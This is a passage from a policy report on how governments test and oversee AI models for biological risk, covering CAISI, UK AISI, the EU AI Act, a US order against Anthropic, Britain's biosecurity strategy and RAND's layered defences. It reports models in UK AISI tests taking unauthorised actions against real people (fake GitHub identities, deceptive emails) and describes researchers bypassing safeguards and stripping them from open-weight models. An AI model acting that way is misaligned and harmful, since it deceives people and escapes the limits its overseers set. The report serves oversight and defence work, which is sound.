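Running a model without its safeguards also carries risks. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that two models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during UK AISI's cybersecurity tests in July 2026. They created fake identities on the software site GitHub and sent deceptive emails. UK AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off key safety filters, and it is now building new network controls. A biological evaluation of an agent without safeguards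 would need the same containment.

After the test, CAISI sends its findings to the company, which can voluntarily improve its product, and the taskforce lets other agencies see what the model can do. Neither of NIST's announcements mentions DNA suppliers or local health departments.

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, at a rate of roughly two a month since the first agreements. The total is good evidence of regular access, but NIST doesn't break it down by subject, so it is hard to tell from it how thoroughly anyone tested for biological risk.

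### Biological testing in Britain

UK AISI began testing models' knowledge of biology soon after the British government founded it in November 2023. In May 2024, it reported that several leading models had answered more than 600 expert-written chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with PhD-level training. It kept the questions private. A model trained on published questions can score well without being more capable.

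UK AISI has also worked on safeguards. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that UK AISI had been attacking its protections against biological misuse since May. OpenAI supplied models that did not refuse requests and unreleased versions of its safeguards. UK AISI sent back more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI fixed some of them by changing its engineering and retraining its classifiers. Such testing is especially useful to a willing company because it can fix faults before most users or attackers know of them. This account comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in presenting the collaboration as a success.

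UK AISI has no legal power to demand access to a model. TIME reported in August 2025 that Google had given UK AISI access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing the model that March. Members of Parliament complained, but Google faced no penalty. Testing after release can still lead to better filters, but people will already have had the chance to misuse the model.

### Consent, a voluntary scheme and compulsion

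What a testing body can do about a refusal, or about an alarming result, depends on its legal footing.

| Legal footing | Who tests | If the company refuses | If the test goes badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | CAISI; UK AISI | No legal penalty | The testers advise and the company decides |
| US scheme under the June 2026 order | Officials from several agencies | No penalty in the order | No consequence in the order; officials would have to use another law |
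| EU AI Act | The European Commission, or experts it appoints | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Commission can require stronger safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |

Companies have reasons to let government bodies test their models. They get help from specialists they would struggle to hire, and they may hope to avoid stricter laws by cooperating. These reasons weaken when a rival is about to launch, which is also when a company is most likely to rush its own tests.

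President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), added a more formal but still voluntary scheme. It requires officials to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before it goes to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that this part of it does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for new models.

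The order does not mention biology, and it names no health official among those who must design the scheme. Biological testing might still happen through CAISI, since the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that assessments under the order may build on CAISI's existing evaluations, which cover biological and chemical risks as well as cyber ones. But the order bases its threshold on cyber ability, so a model that was mediocre at hacking and excellent at virology could fall outside the definition.

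The administration finished its detailed framework for testing AI models in August and decided to share it only with participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September. Nolan's sources describe a review by various officials rather than by one agency. The review covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose national security risks, but the sources said nobody had clearly defined either term. Models that pose biological risks could therefore be covered, but outsiders can't tell whether they are.

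The framework reportedly leaves out models with published weights. Nobody can withdraw these models after release, so testing them beforehand matters more than it does for other models.

The secrecy has drawn criticism from people who otherwise disagree. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants enforceable rules, objects that the public can't rely on a rulebook that only companies have read. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think-tank, calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". There is a good reason to keep test questions secret, particularly in biology, but it doesn't apply to who reviews a model, how long they have and what happens after a bad result.

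The European Union has the strongest formal powers. Its AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The European Commission's AI Office can ask a developer for documents. If the documents are insufficient, or if the Commission's panel of independent scientists raises an alert, the Office can evaluate the model or appoint outside experts to do so. It can demand to use the model through the developer's usual interface or to see the source code.

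The Commission can fine a company for refusing access, supplying misleading information or breaking the underlying rules. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. If an evaluation reveals a serious risk, the Commission can first discuss it with the developer and accept binding commitments. If that fails, it can order changes or remove the model from the European market.

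The code of practice that accompanies the Act, published in July 2025, covers biological risk. Companies that sign must always assess whether a model could help people carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, including by lowering the skill they would need. They must decide in advance what level of risk they would accept, test the model against it, normally bring in outside evaluators, and report to the AI Office. The code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined. A company that does not sign must still meet the Act's duties and show in some other way that it does.

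The company in the test case would therefore have to give the AI Office an account of its model's biological risk if it launched in Europe, but it would not need permission to launch. It could also release the model in America first. The Act does little to regulate models still in development, and the Commission's guidelines associate the "general-purpose" category with models that produce language, images or video, so a specialised genome model such as Evo 2 would generally fall outside it. The Commission's powers are also too new for anyone to know how readily it will use them against a company whose products Europeans rely on.

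### The order against Anthropic

Ten days after the executive order, American officials showed that they could stop a release without a licensing law. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It released Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model but has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of cybersecurity partners. On 12 June the government sent the company a letter ordering it to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

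Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company worked with the US government, UK AISI and others before launch, and that together they spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards. The directive concerned access by foreign users, and the published accounts do not suggest that Anthropic had refused access to government testers.

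According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the trigger was a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's cyber safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. In one case, the model also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic replied that older and weaker models could do the same. Most of these details come from Anthropic, and the government did not publish its letter. But according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026), the administration also said it was concerned about the bypassing of safeguards. Bove also cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

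The government began easing its controls on 26 June, when it sent a letter allowing more than 100 American companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5 but leaving the limits on Fable 5 unchanged (Fortune, 2026). It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new classifier that the company says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards, but the public learned their verdict from Anthropic, which says they agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

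Commerce most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The Act lets the department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Officials have often sent such letters to firms selling chips to China, but they had never before used one to bar all foreigners from a commercial AI model.

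A law about weapons of mass destruction would seem to fit a biological finding at least as well as a cyber one. But as a biosecurity safeguard, an export control is clearly incomplete because it restricts only foreigners. If the company could check nationality, an American who wanted to cause an outbreak could keep using the model. The 12 June order removed everyone's access only because Anthropic could not check users' nationality.

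The episode also makes consent to government testing less clearly voluntary in the United States. Anthropic afterwards promised the government earlier access to both models and safeguards, staff to work beside its evaluators, and computing power for their tests. The company made these voluntary promises just after losing its best products for more than two weeks and while preparing to sell shares to the public. Other developers will have noticed, and officials may get more cooperation than the memoranda alone would have produced. However, no company knows what result will lead to an order.

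Anthropic argues that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. It also proposes a common scale for rating methods of bypassing a model's safeguards by how much ability they unlock, how many tasks they work for, how much effort they need and how easily others could find them. Officials could use such a scale to decide in advance which discoveries justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic designed the scale for cyberattacks, and biology would need its own version, since a method that unlocks a single dangerous task might matter more than one that unlocks dozens of minor ones.

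### A few tests or many

Testing bodies also have to choose what to test for, and some biosecurity specialists want a shorter list than companies use. Jaspreet Pannu and colleagues, several of them at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, argue in *AI could pose pandemic-scale biosecurity risks. Here's how to make it safer* (Nature, November 2024) that tests should give priority to capabilities that could help somebody cause an epidemic or pandemic. Companies' safety reports commonly cover general biological knowledge, planning, laboratory troubleshooting and the use of biological software, and often chemical hazards.

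The main reason to keep the list of tests short and limited to pandemic-level risk is the scale of harm, since a contagious disease can spread to other continents while a poison harms only the people exposed to it. A short list also gives officials results they can act on. A company with thirty scores can usually point to some reassuring ones, but a clear failure on one of three agreed tests is hard to dismiss. If filters follow the same priorities, they will interfere with the ordinary work of fewer scientists.

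Companies can argue that nobody yet knows which test predicts danger. Recent models outscored leading experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, yet in a laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues found no clear benefit for novices using mid-2025 models. Two government bodies that each relied on a different one of these tests could have reached opposite conclusions about how worried to be. Broad tests can also show that a model's ordinary skills are improving before it acquires dangerous ones, and they cover smaller attacks, which may be more likely than a pandemic.

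A chemistry test published in October 2026 offers some support for testing models broadly. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations, developed DualChem with CAISI, and FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes the results. Scale ran the test's 600 questions, which cover realistic chemistry with both beneficial and harmful uses, on roughly 30 leading models. Typical accuracy was about 50%, and the best model reached about 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have harmful uses, and they did not refuse more often as the risk rose and the benefit fell. Tests made up only of obviously dangerous requests would not have shown this. However, DualChem measures only written answers, and Scale has a commercial interest in showing that such tests are needed.

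The best tests of pandemic-level risk are also slow. Hong and colleagues gave their participants eight weeks, while officials have at most 30 days under the American scheme. Testers could start earlier on an unfinished version, but Nolan reports that officials told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible. A laboratory trial of a new model will therefore usually finish after the model is on sale, unless the developer starts it much sooner. In a month, officials can question the model, have experts examine its advice, and watch it carry out tasks with biological software.

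AI agents are even harder to test. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate them, told the Associated Press that checking only the final result of an agent, such as one that books a flight, can hide serious mistakes along the way. In biology, checking only the final result can also hide an important success, since an agent might fail at a whole project but complete the one step that a human user could not have managed alone.

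A company needs many tests to adjust its filters, and it has the staff to run them. On balance, a small government centre would do better to own a few tests of pandemic-level risk, keep them private and apply them in the same way to every company's models. It would still need to see the results of the companies' broader tests, because cheap, broad tests can show which models need expensive ones.

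### Turnover, money and goodwill

CAISI is poorly placed to take on even this narrower job. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025 after about a year, according to CNA's *US AI Safety Institute director leaves role*. According to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), the administration hired a new director in April 2026 and fired him within days, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. The article also describes other departures. The center's name has changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

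Turnover especially harms a testing body that depends on companies' consent. Companies hand over their most valuable unreleased products to people they trust, and specialists in other agencies need to know whom to call. A director who lasts a few months can't build much of either relationship.

The centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, although most of the leading developers are American. It covers cyber, chemical and foreign-technology risks as well as biology. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more funding and support. The company may want a competent tester, and it would also benefit from an official body that can vouch for its models. Neither motive makes the request wrong, but it is odd for an inspector to have a company it inspects as one of its more prominent advocates.

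CAISI's independence is also in doubt. In June 2026 the White House issued a directive restricting its work, according to Gizmodo, citing The Wall Street Journal. By August members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its safety reports. Two former officials later told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISI's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political staff could soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president might bring the centre more influence and money. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill called the FRONTIER Act, wants oversight in a civilian agency where outsiders can question it.

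The halt in publishing may do the most harm. A body that can't compel companies to act has one real means of pressure, which is to tell customers, journalists and legislators what it found. If CAISI publishes nothing, a company can ignore its warnings without public consequences. American car-safety regulators publish their crash-test results, and a manufacturer with a bad score has to explain it to buyers. Biological findings need more discretion than crash tests, but a testing body could still publish which models it examined, how long it had, whether it tested them without safeguards, and whether the developer fixed the problems it reported.

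If CAISI had legal power to demand models, it would no longer depend on developers' goodwill for access, but it would still be short of money and experts. UK AISI has a larger budget but also cannot compel access. If Congress could pass only one reform soon, giving CAISI a stable budget and a director with a fixed term would probably achieve more than giving it the power to compel, because the largest American developers have mostly agreed to testing already. This priority would change if one of them stopped cooperating, and the company with the most alarming result would have the strongest reason to stop.

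## Dividing the work among departments and layers of defence

A body that tests AI models can find out that one of them is dangerous, but it can't screen DNA orders, watch for outbreaks or stock vaccines. A portfolio model leaves each of those jobs with whoever is equipped to do it. Civil servants think of a portfolio as a list of tasks, each assigned to a department, while security analysts think of it as a set of defences, chosen so that somebody who gets past one is likely to run into another that works differently. A government can assign every task on its list and still have a poor set of defences, because several defences may share a weakness that no single department can see.

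Britain has a detailed list of tasks. RAND, an American research institute, has designed a set of defences specifically against biological attacks that use AI.

### Fifteen outcomes and their owners

The British government published its Biological Security Strategy in June 2023, aiming to make the country resilient to biological threats by 2030. The strategy covers natural outbreaks, accidents and deliberate attacks, whether they affect people, animals or plants. Officials divided the work into 15 outcomes under four headings (understand, prevent, detect and respond) and added three "strategic enablers" that support all the rest. The government's *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report June 2023* (2025), the first public account of progress, names an owner for each.

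| Owner | What it is responsible for |
|---|---|
| Cabinet Office | The Biothreats Radar; data sharing; exercises; response plans; governance of the whole strategy |
| UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) | Public information; biosurveillance; rapid diagnostic tests; vaccines and treatments, with the health department |
| Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) | Responsible innovation, including AI; a share of the enabler on science and industry |
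| Counter-Proliferation and Arms Control Centre | Preventing the development and use of biological weapons |
| Home Office | Biological security at the border |
| Ministry of Defence | Microbial forensics, which means working out where a pathogen came from |
| Foreign Office | International response and leadership; a share of the work on infectious disease |
| Environment department | Cleaning up contaminated sites; a share of the work on infectious disease |
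| Health department | Shares of the work on infectious disease, vaccines, and science and industry |

Thirteen of the 15 outcomes have a single owner. The Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the other departments, has a taskforce of officials and outside experts to track delivery. Officials from across government meet every quarter under a director general, a rank just below the civil servant who heads a department. Departments record their progress in one database twice a year, and the Cabinet Office keeps internal measures for every outcome. Since 2025 the government has published a report each July on what it has done and what it plans to do next.

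The British arrangement has lasted better than its American counterparts. A Conservative government wrote the strategy, and the Labour government that took office in 2024 kept its intended outcomes, whereas the White House pandemic office lost its entire staff within months of a change of president. The British arrangement has probably lasted because its tasks belong to permanent departments, which continue them under any government. Britain also got further in documenting its plans and progress. The public can compare what British officials promised in July 2025 with what they reported a year later, while the American biodefence committee of 2018 struggled even to get its milestones approved.

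The comparison has limits because the government assesses its own work. It has not published the measures behind the database, and officials say they leave some activities out of the reports for national security reasons.

### What became of the promises on AI

AI falls mainly under outcome 5, which belongs to DSIT. Its title, that the UK should be "a world leader in responsible innovation", mentions neither AI nor weapons. The table compares the department's main promises of July 2025 with the position in the second progress report, the UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026).

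| Promised in July 2025 | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Put the guidance on screening synthetic DNA into practice, and make it law if necessary | Officials had surveyed how widely people were following it; they were still deciding whether to make it law |
| Develop policy on the risks from biological data | DSIT had published guidance for major holders of genomic data and would consider making it law |
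| Develop policy on risks where engineering biology meets new technologies | Ministers would "scope options to legislate", including on AI-enabled biological capabilities |
| Consult an expert panel every quarter | The panel had taken on a second group of outside experts |

Two years of work on screening had produced voluntary guidance and a survey of its use. Suppliers who ignored the guidance faced no penalty. The promise was to legislate "as soon as parliamentary time allows", a phrase British ministers use when they haven't set a date.

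The third row of the table also shows a commitment that officials later left out. In 2025, they committed to work on new technologies and gave AI as an example. When they listed that year's commitments in 2026, they included biological data and DNA screening but omitted the work on new technologies. They may have simply shortened the list, but someone who read only the 2026 report would not know that the department had promised anything on new technologies.

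The plan for hospital sequencing, by contrast, is easy to judge. In this service, laboratories read all the genetic material in a patient's sample to find the cause of a severe infection. The government said it would expand the service from 10 hospital trusts to as many as 30. It reached 18 sites, which returned a diagnosis in seven hours on average, compared with two or three days for standard tests. The service is useful, and the government partly met its target. Nobody can judge the AI promises this way, because they had no number or deadline.

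UK AISI, which is part of DSIT, published a report on trends in advanced AI in December 2025, and by then its testers had worked with companies on thresholds for biological risk. DSIT also took part in technical talks with the European Union on DNA screening. But the department's second job is to help the industry grow. Its achievements under outcome 5 include a £45 million fund for British engineering biology, and some of the firms that benefit from that growth would have to pay for compulsory screening. The department has the same mixed motives as the US Commerce Department, though this doesn't prove that commercial interests slowed the guidance.

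Other departments also handle AI. UKHSA uses it to predict which strains of bird flu could jump to people, and the Ministry of Defence has funded AI tools that look for signs of genetic engineering. British officials have presented a paper on AI risks to the Australia Group, whose member governments coordinate export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. Specialists are doing work they understand, as they should in a portfolio. The quarterly meeting is responsible for making sure that the departments' work fits together, and the government has asked it to check that their priorities reflect rapid changes in technology.

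### Exercise Pegasus

Exercise Pegasus, which the government had planned for autumn 2025, tested the British structure. It was the largest national pandemic exercise in the country's history and the first top-tier one since 2016. Thousands of people, from first responders to ministers, took part across every region and nation of the UK.

The organisers invented a new enterovirus that spread from a fictional island. Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis. Over three main days, participants had to respond to the disease as it emerged, try to contain it, and limit the damage once containment failed. The designers kept the details secret beforehand so that people would react roughly as they would in a real crisis.

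Officials used Pegasus to try out a response plan for hospitals and social care and to validate the Biothreats Radar. In July 2026 the UK government promised to publish the findings that winter, with recommendations and a process for following them up. GAO had found such follow-up to be weak among American agencies. The July account describes the exercise's scale and scenario but does not assess how well departments performed, so at that point Pegasus showed only that the government could organise such a test.

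The scenario also began with a disease that was already spreading, so it mainly tested the departments that detect and respond to an attack rather than those that are supposed to prevent one. Nobody had to decide what to do about an alarming result from an AI company. The exercises planned for the following year include one on the deliberate release of a biological hazard, but none on the published list starts with a finding about an AI model. Such an exercise would be cheap. The organisers could give DSIT an invented test result and check which of the other owners heard about it within the week.

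### Nine defences for different attackers

The British strategy divides tasks among departments, while a design published in August 2026 starts with the people who might carry out an attack (RAND, 2026). Its lead author, Steph Guerra, is a molecular biologist who helped the US government build its capacity to test AI models at NIST. Her team traced the steps from first idea to finished weapon and asked where different kinds of attacker would struggle.

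The team considered only events at least ten times the scale of COVID-19. Guerra said on a podcast from RAND (2026) that COVID-19 killed about 7 million people by the confirmed count, while the 1918 influenza killed an estimated 50 to 100 million. The size threshold keeps the list of defences short, but the resulting portfolio may do little about smaller attacks.

ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes six attacker profiles, from an individual or small group with few resources to a state whose science is close to America's. The team found that attackers who are easy to obstruct tend to be hard to deter. An ideological group may not care about punishment but can fail because it cannot get materials or advice. A state can make its own materials and train its own models, but others can retaliate against its territory and population.

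RAND's nine measures fall into four groups. The table's last column adds the bodies that would have to do most of the work.

| Purpose | Measures | Attackers they suit best | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict information and AI tools | Three, including safeguards for open models and managed access to sensitive systems | Individuals and groups with few resources | AI companies; scientists who publish tools and data |
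| Restrict materials | One: wider screening of products and customers | Individuals and groups with few resources | DNA and laboratory suppliers |
| Notice misuse | Two: monitoring how people use AI models, and sharing warning signs | Both weak and strong attackers, since detection can lead to an arrest or raise the fear of one | AI companies, suppliers and security agencies together |
| Deter | Three: early warning, attribution and fast outbreak response | States and well-funded groups | Health agencies, forensic laboratories and defence ministries |

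Unusually, this design includes vaccines and hospital sequencing as deterrents. Its reasoning is that attackers weigh what an attack would achieve against the consequences they would face. An attack achieves less if health agencies can contain the outbreak quickly, and the pathogen's maker can expect punishment if forensic laboratories can trace it back to them.

British experience gives some reason to doubt that attribution deters states. Britain blamed Russia for the 2018 chemical attack in Salisbury. Later, the UK and four other European countries identified the toxin that killed the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny and blamed the Russian state. The UK government describes Russia's breaches of the weapons treaties as repeated, so being caught once evidently did not prevent another attempt. However, poisoning one person is very different from releasing a contagious disease, which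 could spread back to the country that released it. Guerra says only that early detection and attribution "might" slow a state down.

The measures that restrict information have a more immediate problem with models whose weights are published. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Guerra reports that her team tested several of these models and found that their abilities were close to those of the leading commercial ones and that removing their safeguards was trivial and cheap. One of RAND's nine measures depends on safeguards that resist tampering, which researchers are trying to build, but she says it is unclear whether anyone will succeed. She adds, however, that getting information out of a model is only a small step towards an attack, and that nobody has a good way of testing the risk from beginning to end.

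Restrictions would also hinder scientists. Biologists publish most of their tools and data freely because other people use them to find cures. Guerra said in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* that she wants large new projects to produce biological data, with tiers of access that reserve the data most open to misuse for legitimate scientists. Managers of human genome data already restrict access in a similar way to protect privacy. Tiered access would work less well for data that are already public, since people have copies.

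According to ScholarPeer, the hardest measures in RAND's design would take more than four years to build, and several lose much of their value if the United States acts alone. For example, an American screening rule does little about an order placed with a foreign supplier that doesn't screen. Any government that adopts the design will have only part of it in place for the next few years, and should know which attackers the missing measures were meant to stop.

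Compared with this design, the British portfolio looks stronger in the later layers of defence than in the earlier ones. The government has assigned responsibility for biosurveillance, forensics and vaccines, and has announced more than £1.83 billion for a network of national biosecurity centres. These investments help against any outbreak, natural or deliberate, and may deter a state. The measures most likely to stop a lone attacker are limits on access to AI tools and the screening of DNA orders, but for these the government relies mostly on companies' consent. This imbalance isn't surprising, because departments had laboratories and hospitals long before they had a policy on chatbots.

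### Choosing what to build first

No government can start nine programmes at once with equal energy. Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use*, tried to put the possible measures in order. They gathered proposals from earlier reports, most of which had dealt with one measure or a handful, and arranged them by the step towards a weapon at which each would apply. They then judged how feasible each measure was likely to be and how much difference it would make. Seven strategies came out as priorities:

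- removing dangerous knowledge from models, a group of five related measures
- filters on what people put into biological design tools and what they get out
- AI agents that do biosecurity work
- rewards for people who find and report weaknesses in safeguards
- better enforcement of existing rules on materials and equipment
- stronger biosurveillance and attribution
- checks on the records of how a design was made before a supplier makes the DNA

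The ranking reflects the informed judgement of five authors and includes no data on how well the measures perform. Aurelia Attal-Juncqua, one of the five, also worked on RAND's August report, so agreement between the two lists, such as on biosurveillance and attribution, is not independent confirmation.

Other evidence makes some of the entries look less feasible. Removing knowledge from a published model may not last, as Evo 2 showed, and filters do little to prevent misuse of the many biological tools that people can run themselves. Better enforcement of existing rules needs no new science and perhaps no new law, so a government that wants to act quickly could reasonably start with that.

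Scoring each measure separately also fails to account for how its value depends on the measures already in place. A second filter that catches the same people as the first adds almost nothing, however feasible it is.

### When several layers fail together

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. The numbers are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose an attacker has to pass four layers: a model's filters, user vetting, synthesis screening and laboratory rules. Each layer lets 30% of attempts through. If the layers fail independently, meaning that getting past one doesn't change the chance of getting past the next, only 0.81% of attempts (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3) get past all four.

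Now suppose there is a 10% chance that something defeats all four layers at once, letting every attempt through. The other 90% of the time, the layers work as before and 0.81% of attempts get through. The total is 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.0081), or about 10.7%, which is about 13 times the earlier 0.81%.

In this version, the joint failure lowers the share of attempts each layer stops from 70% to 63% overall. This drop is not the main reason for the result, because 10.2% of attempts still get through if each layer is improved until it again stops 70% overall.

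The calculation also shows where effort would be well spent. Each row after the first two changes one thing about the case in which the layers can fail together.

| Situation | Attempts that get through |
|---|---|
| Four layers that fail independently | 0.81% |
| The same layers with a 10% chance of joint failure | 10.7% |
| A fifth layer of the same kind, which fails along with the others | 10.2% |
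| Each of the four layers stops 80% instead of 70% when there is no joint failure | 10.1% |
| The chance of joint failure falls from 10% to 5% | 5.8% |
| A fifth layer that stops only 50% but does not share the failure | 5.4% |

A department's targets probably encourage it to improve its own layer, but doing so barely changes the total. Finding and fixing the shared weakness almost halves the total, as does adding a rather poor layer of a different kind. None of the four owners would discover this from their own results, so somebody has to be responsible for looking for shared failures.

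In practice, layers of defence could fail together for several reasons. A scientist who meant harm but held a university post might satisfy an AI company's vetting, a DNA supplier's customer checks and the laboratory's own rules, because all three rely on the same evidence of good character. Suppliers that use similar screening software miss the same dangerous sequences, as Wittmann's team showed with AI-designed proteins. A new AI model would also weaken several layers as soon as it was released if it were better than earlier models at all three things Guerra identifies as dangers from AI: helping people who lack skill, helping people get past controls on materials, and producing designs that do not exist in nature.

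*Toward relational biosecurity* makes a related case for studying AI tools, data and experiments as one connected system. It calls on researchers to map how errors and information pass between the parts, because some points of failure can't be found by examining a single tool. Such a map would help people looking for shared failures, but it would have to be kept from attackers, who would find it equally useful.

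The calculation leaves out repeated attempts. Someone blocked by a filter loses little if nobody notices, and at 0.81% per attempt, ten independent attempts would have nearly an 8% chance of at least one success. This is a good argument for RAND's two detection measures. Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* summarises RAND's view that separate signs of misuse can look harmless until somebody puts them together.

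### Gaps, habits and money

Tasks can be missed even when every outcome has an owner. For example, an AI agent might help someone in Britain to run a foreign genome model and then order DNA. DSIT owns the screening guidance, the Counter-Proliferation and Arms Control Centre owns the prevention of biological weapons, and the Home Office is working on the security of dangerous pathogens. Each could reasonably assume that another was handling the case. The quarterly meeting exists partly to catch such cases, and officials there discussed a plan for risks that cut across departments in the year to July 2026, but they can discuss a gap only after someone has noticed it.

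One remedy is to write down what each measure depends on as well as who is responsible for it. RAND and Helena, an organisation that supports work on global problems, tried this in two workshops in Washington. *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, 2026) reports on the first, held in January 2026. At the second, in May, 15 specialists turned the measures into plans that specified resources, dependencies and signs of success (RAND, *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats*). A list of dependencies might have shown British officials that they were relying on suppliers to follow voluntary guidance.

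Items already in a portfolio also tend to stay there. The 15 British outcomes and their owners were the same in July 2026 as a year earlier, although AI had changed a great deal. Stability helps departments plan, and an outcome on plant disease is still worthwhile when chatbots improve. But each existing item has a team whose jobs depend on it, and a new item has no such team to argue for it. The government's list of achievements for 2026 includes a gold medal at the Chelsea Flower Show for an exhibit on plant pests. The exhibit may well have been good value, but the published reports give no way to compare it with employing another specialist in AI and biology.

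Even a good comparison would be of limited use unless someone could act on it. The Cabinet Office went further than the American committee did, reviewing all the government's biosecurity spending and analysing priorities up to 2030. However, departments fund most outcomes from their own budgets. The main shared source is £15 million from the Integrated Security Fund, which is for high-priority threats to national security. That is less than 1% of the sum announced for the new biosecurity centres, and officials have spread it over projects as different as wastewater testing, vets' visits to poultry farms and a study of imported meat for raw pet food.

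A modest reform would give the Cabinet Office taskforce a larger reserve that it can move between outcomes during the year, and a small team that tests the defences as a set and reports to the lead minister. The team would need the right to test a department's safeguards without that department's permission. Departments would resist this, much as American agencies resisted diverting money from their core missions. Without such a team, the search for shared failures would be left to people who each control only one layer.

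### The test case in a divided system

If the company with the worrying result took it to Britain a few weeks before launch, it would probably go to UK AISI, so DSIT would learn of the result almost at once. UKHSA, the Home Office and the Ministry of Defence would need to hear next. In 2026 the government adopted a rule that departments should share data by default, but officials wrote it for disease surveillance, not for companies' confidential test results. If the finding arrived just after a quarterly meeting, the next one might come after launch. Officials could call a special meeting, provided someone recognised that the problem concerned more than one department.

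No owner in the strategy has the power to delay the release. DSIT and ministers could ask the company to wait, but the legislation that might give them authority was still an option to "scope" in July 2026. Whichever body did the extra work would also have to pay for it. If UKHSA wanted more sequencing in hospitals, it would have to take the money from something else or ask for a share of a small fund that already had other commitments.

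RAND's approach would at least help officials decide where to start. The company's finding concerns people with modest training, so the danger from individuals and small groups grows most. New forensic laboratories would do little about them in the next few weeks, but tighter user vetting and more careful screening of DNA orders could help quickly. Before relying on either, officials should ask UK AISI whether the same model helps people get past those checks. If it does, releasing it would weaken the layers of defence meant to offset its risks, and ministers would have a much stronger case for asking the company to wait.

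## Repeated assessments and triggers for action

Ministers who ask a company to delay a launch must also decide how long the delay should last and what they need to learn before allowing the launch. The periodic assessment model is meant to settle both questions in advance, through reviews held on set dates or when agreed triggers occur. Governments have found it much easier to promise reviews than to commit to acting on the results.

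### What an assessment needs

An assessment has five parts: a body that carries it out, the evidence it uses, an interval between assessments, a recipient for the result, and an action the recipient must then take. A compulsory car inspection has all five. A mechanic checks the brakes, and the owner of a car that fails can't legally drive it until someone repairs it. If the law didn't require the repair, careful owners would still fix their brakes, but others would keep driving with faulty ones.

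The required action can be milder than a ban. For example, a law could require a minister to publish a decision, with reasons, within 30 days, even if the decision is to leave the safeguards unchanged. This would take little effort and would stop the minister from quietly ignoring a bad result. The same duty could make a company loosen a filter that blocks vaccine researchers without protecting anyone.

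An assessor's choice of evidence affects who can act on it. Assessors who read published papers need no permission, but they learn of a new capability months after the developer does. Those who test unreleased models learn of it early, but they usually need the company's consent and may have to keep the results confidential, so fewer people can respond.

### Britain's first trends report

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has better evidence than most assessors. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published on 18 December 2025, draws on two years of tests on more than 30 models. Until then, AISI had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies.

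For biology, the testers wrote more than 280 open-ended questions, on which people with doctorates or similar experience scored 38%. Models passed that score in 2024, and by late 2025 the best ones exceeded it by up to 60%. The institute also asked people without a scientific background to write a plan for a laboratory procedure. The odds of writing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high for those with a leading AI model as for those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). For example, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, this odds ratio would mean a success rate of about 54% in the AI group. Writing a feasible plan is also much easier than carrying it out, as the novices in the trial by Hong and colleagues found.

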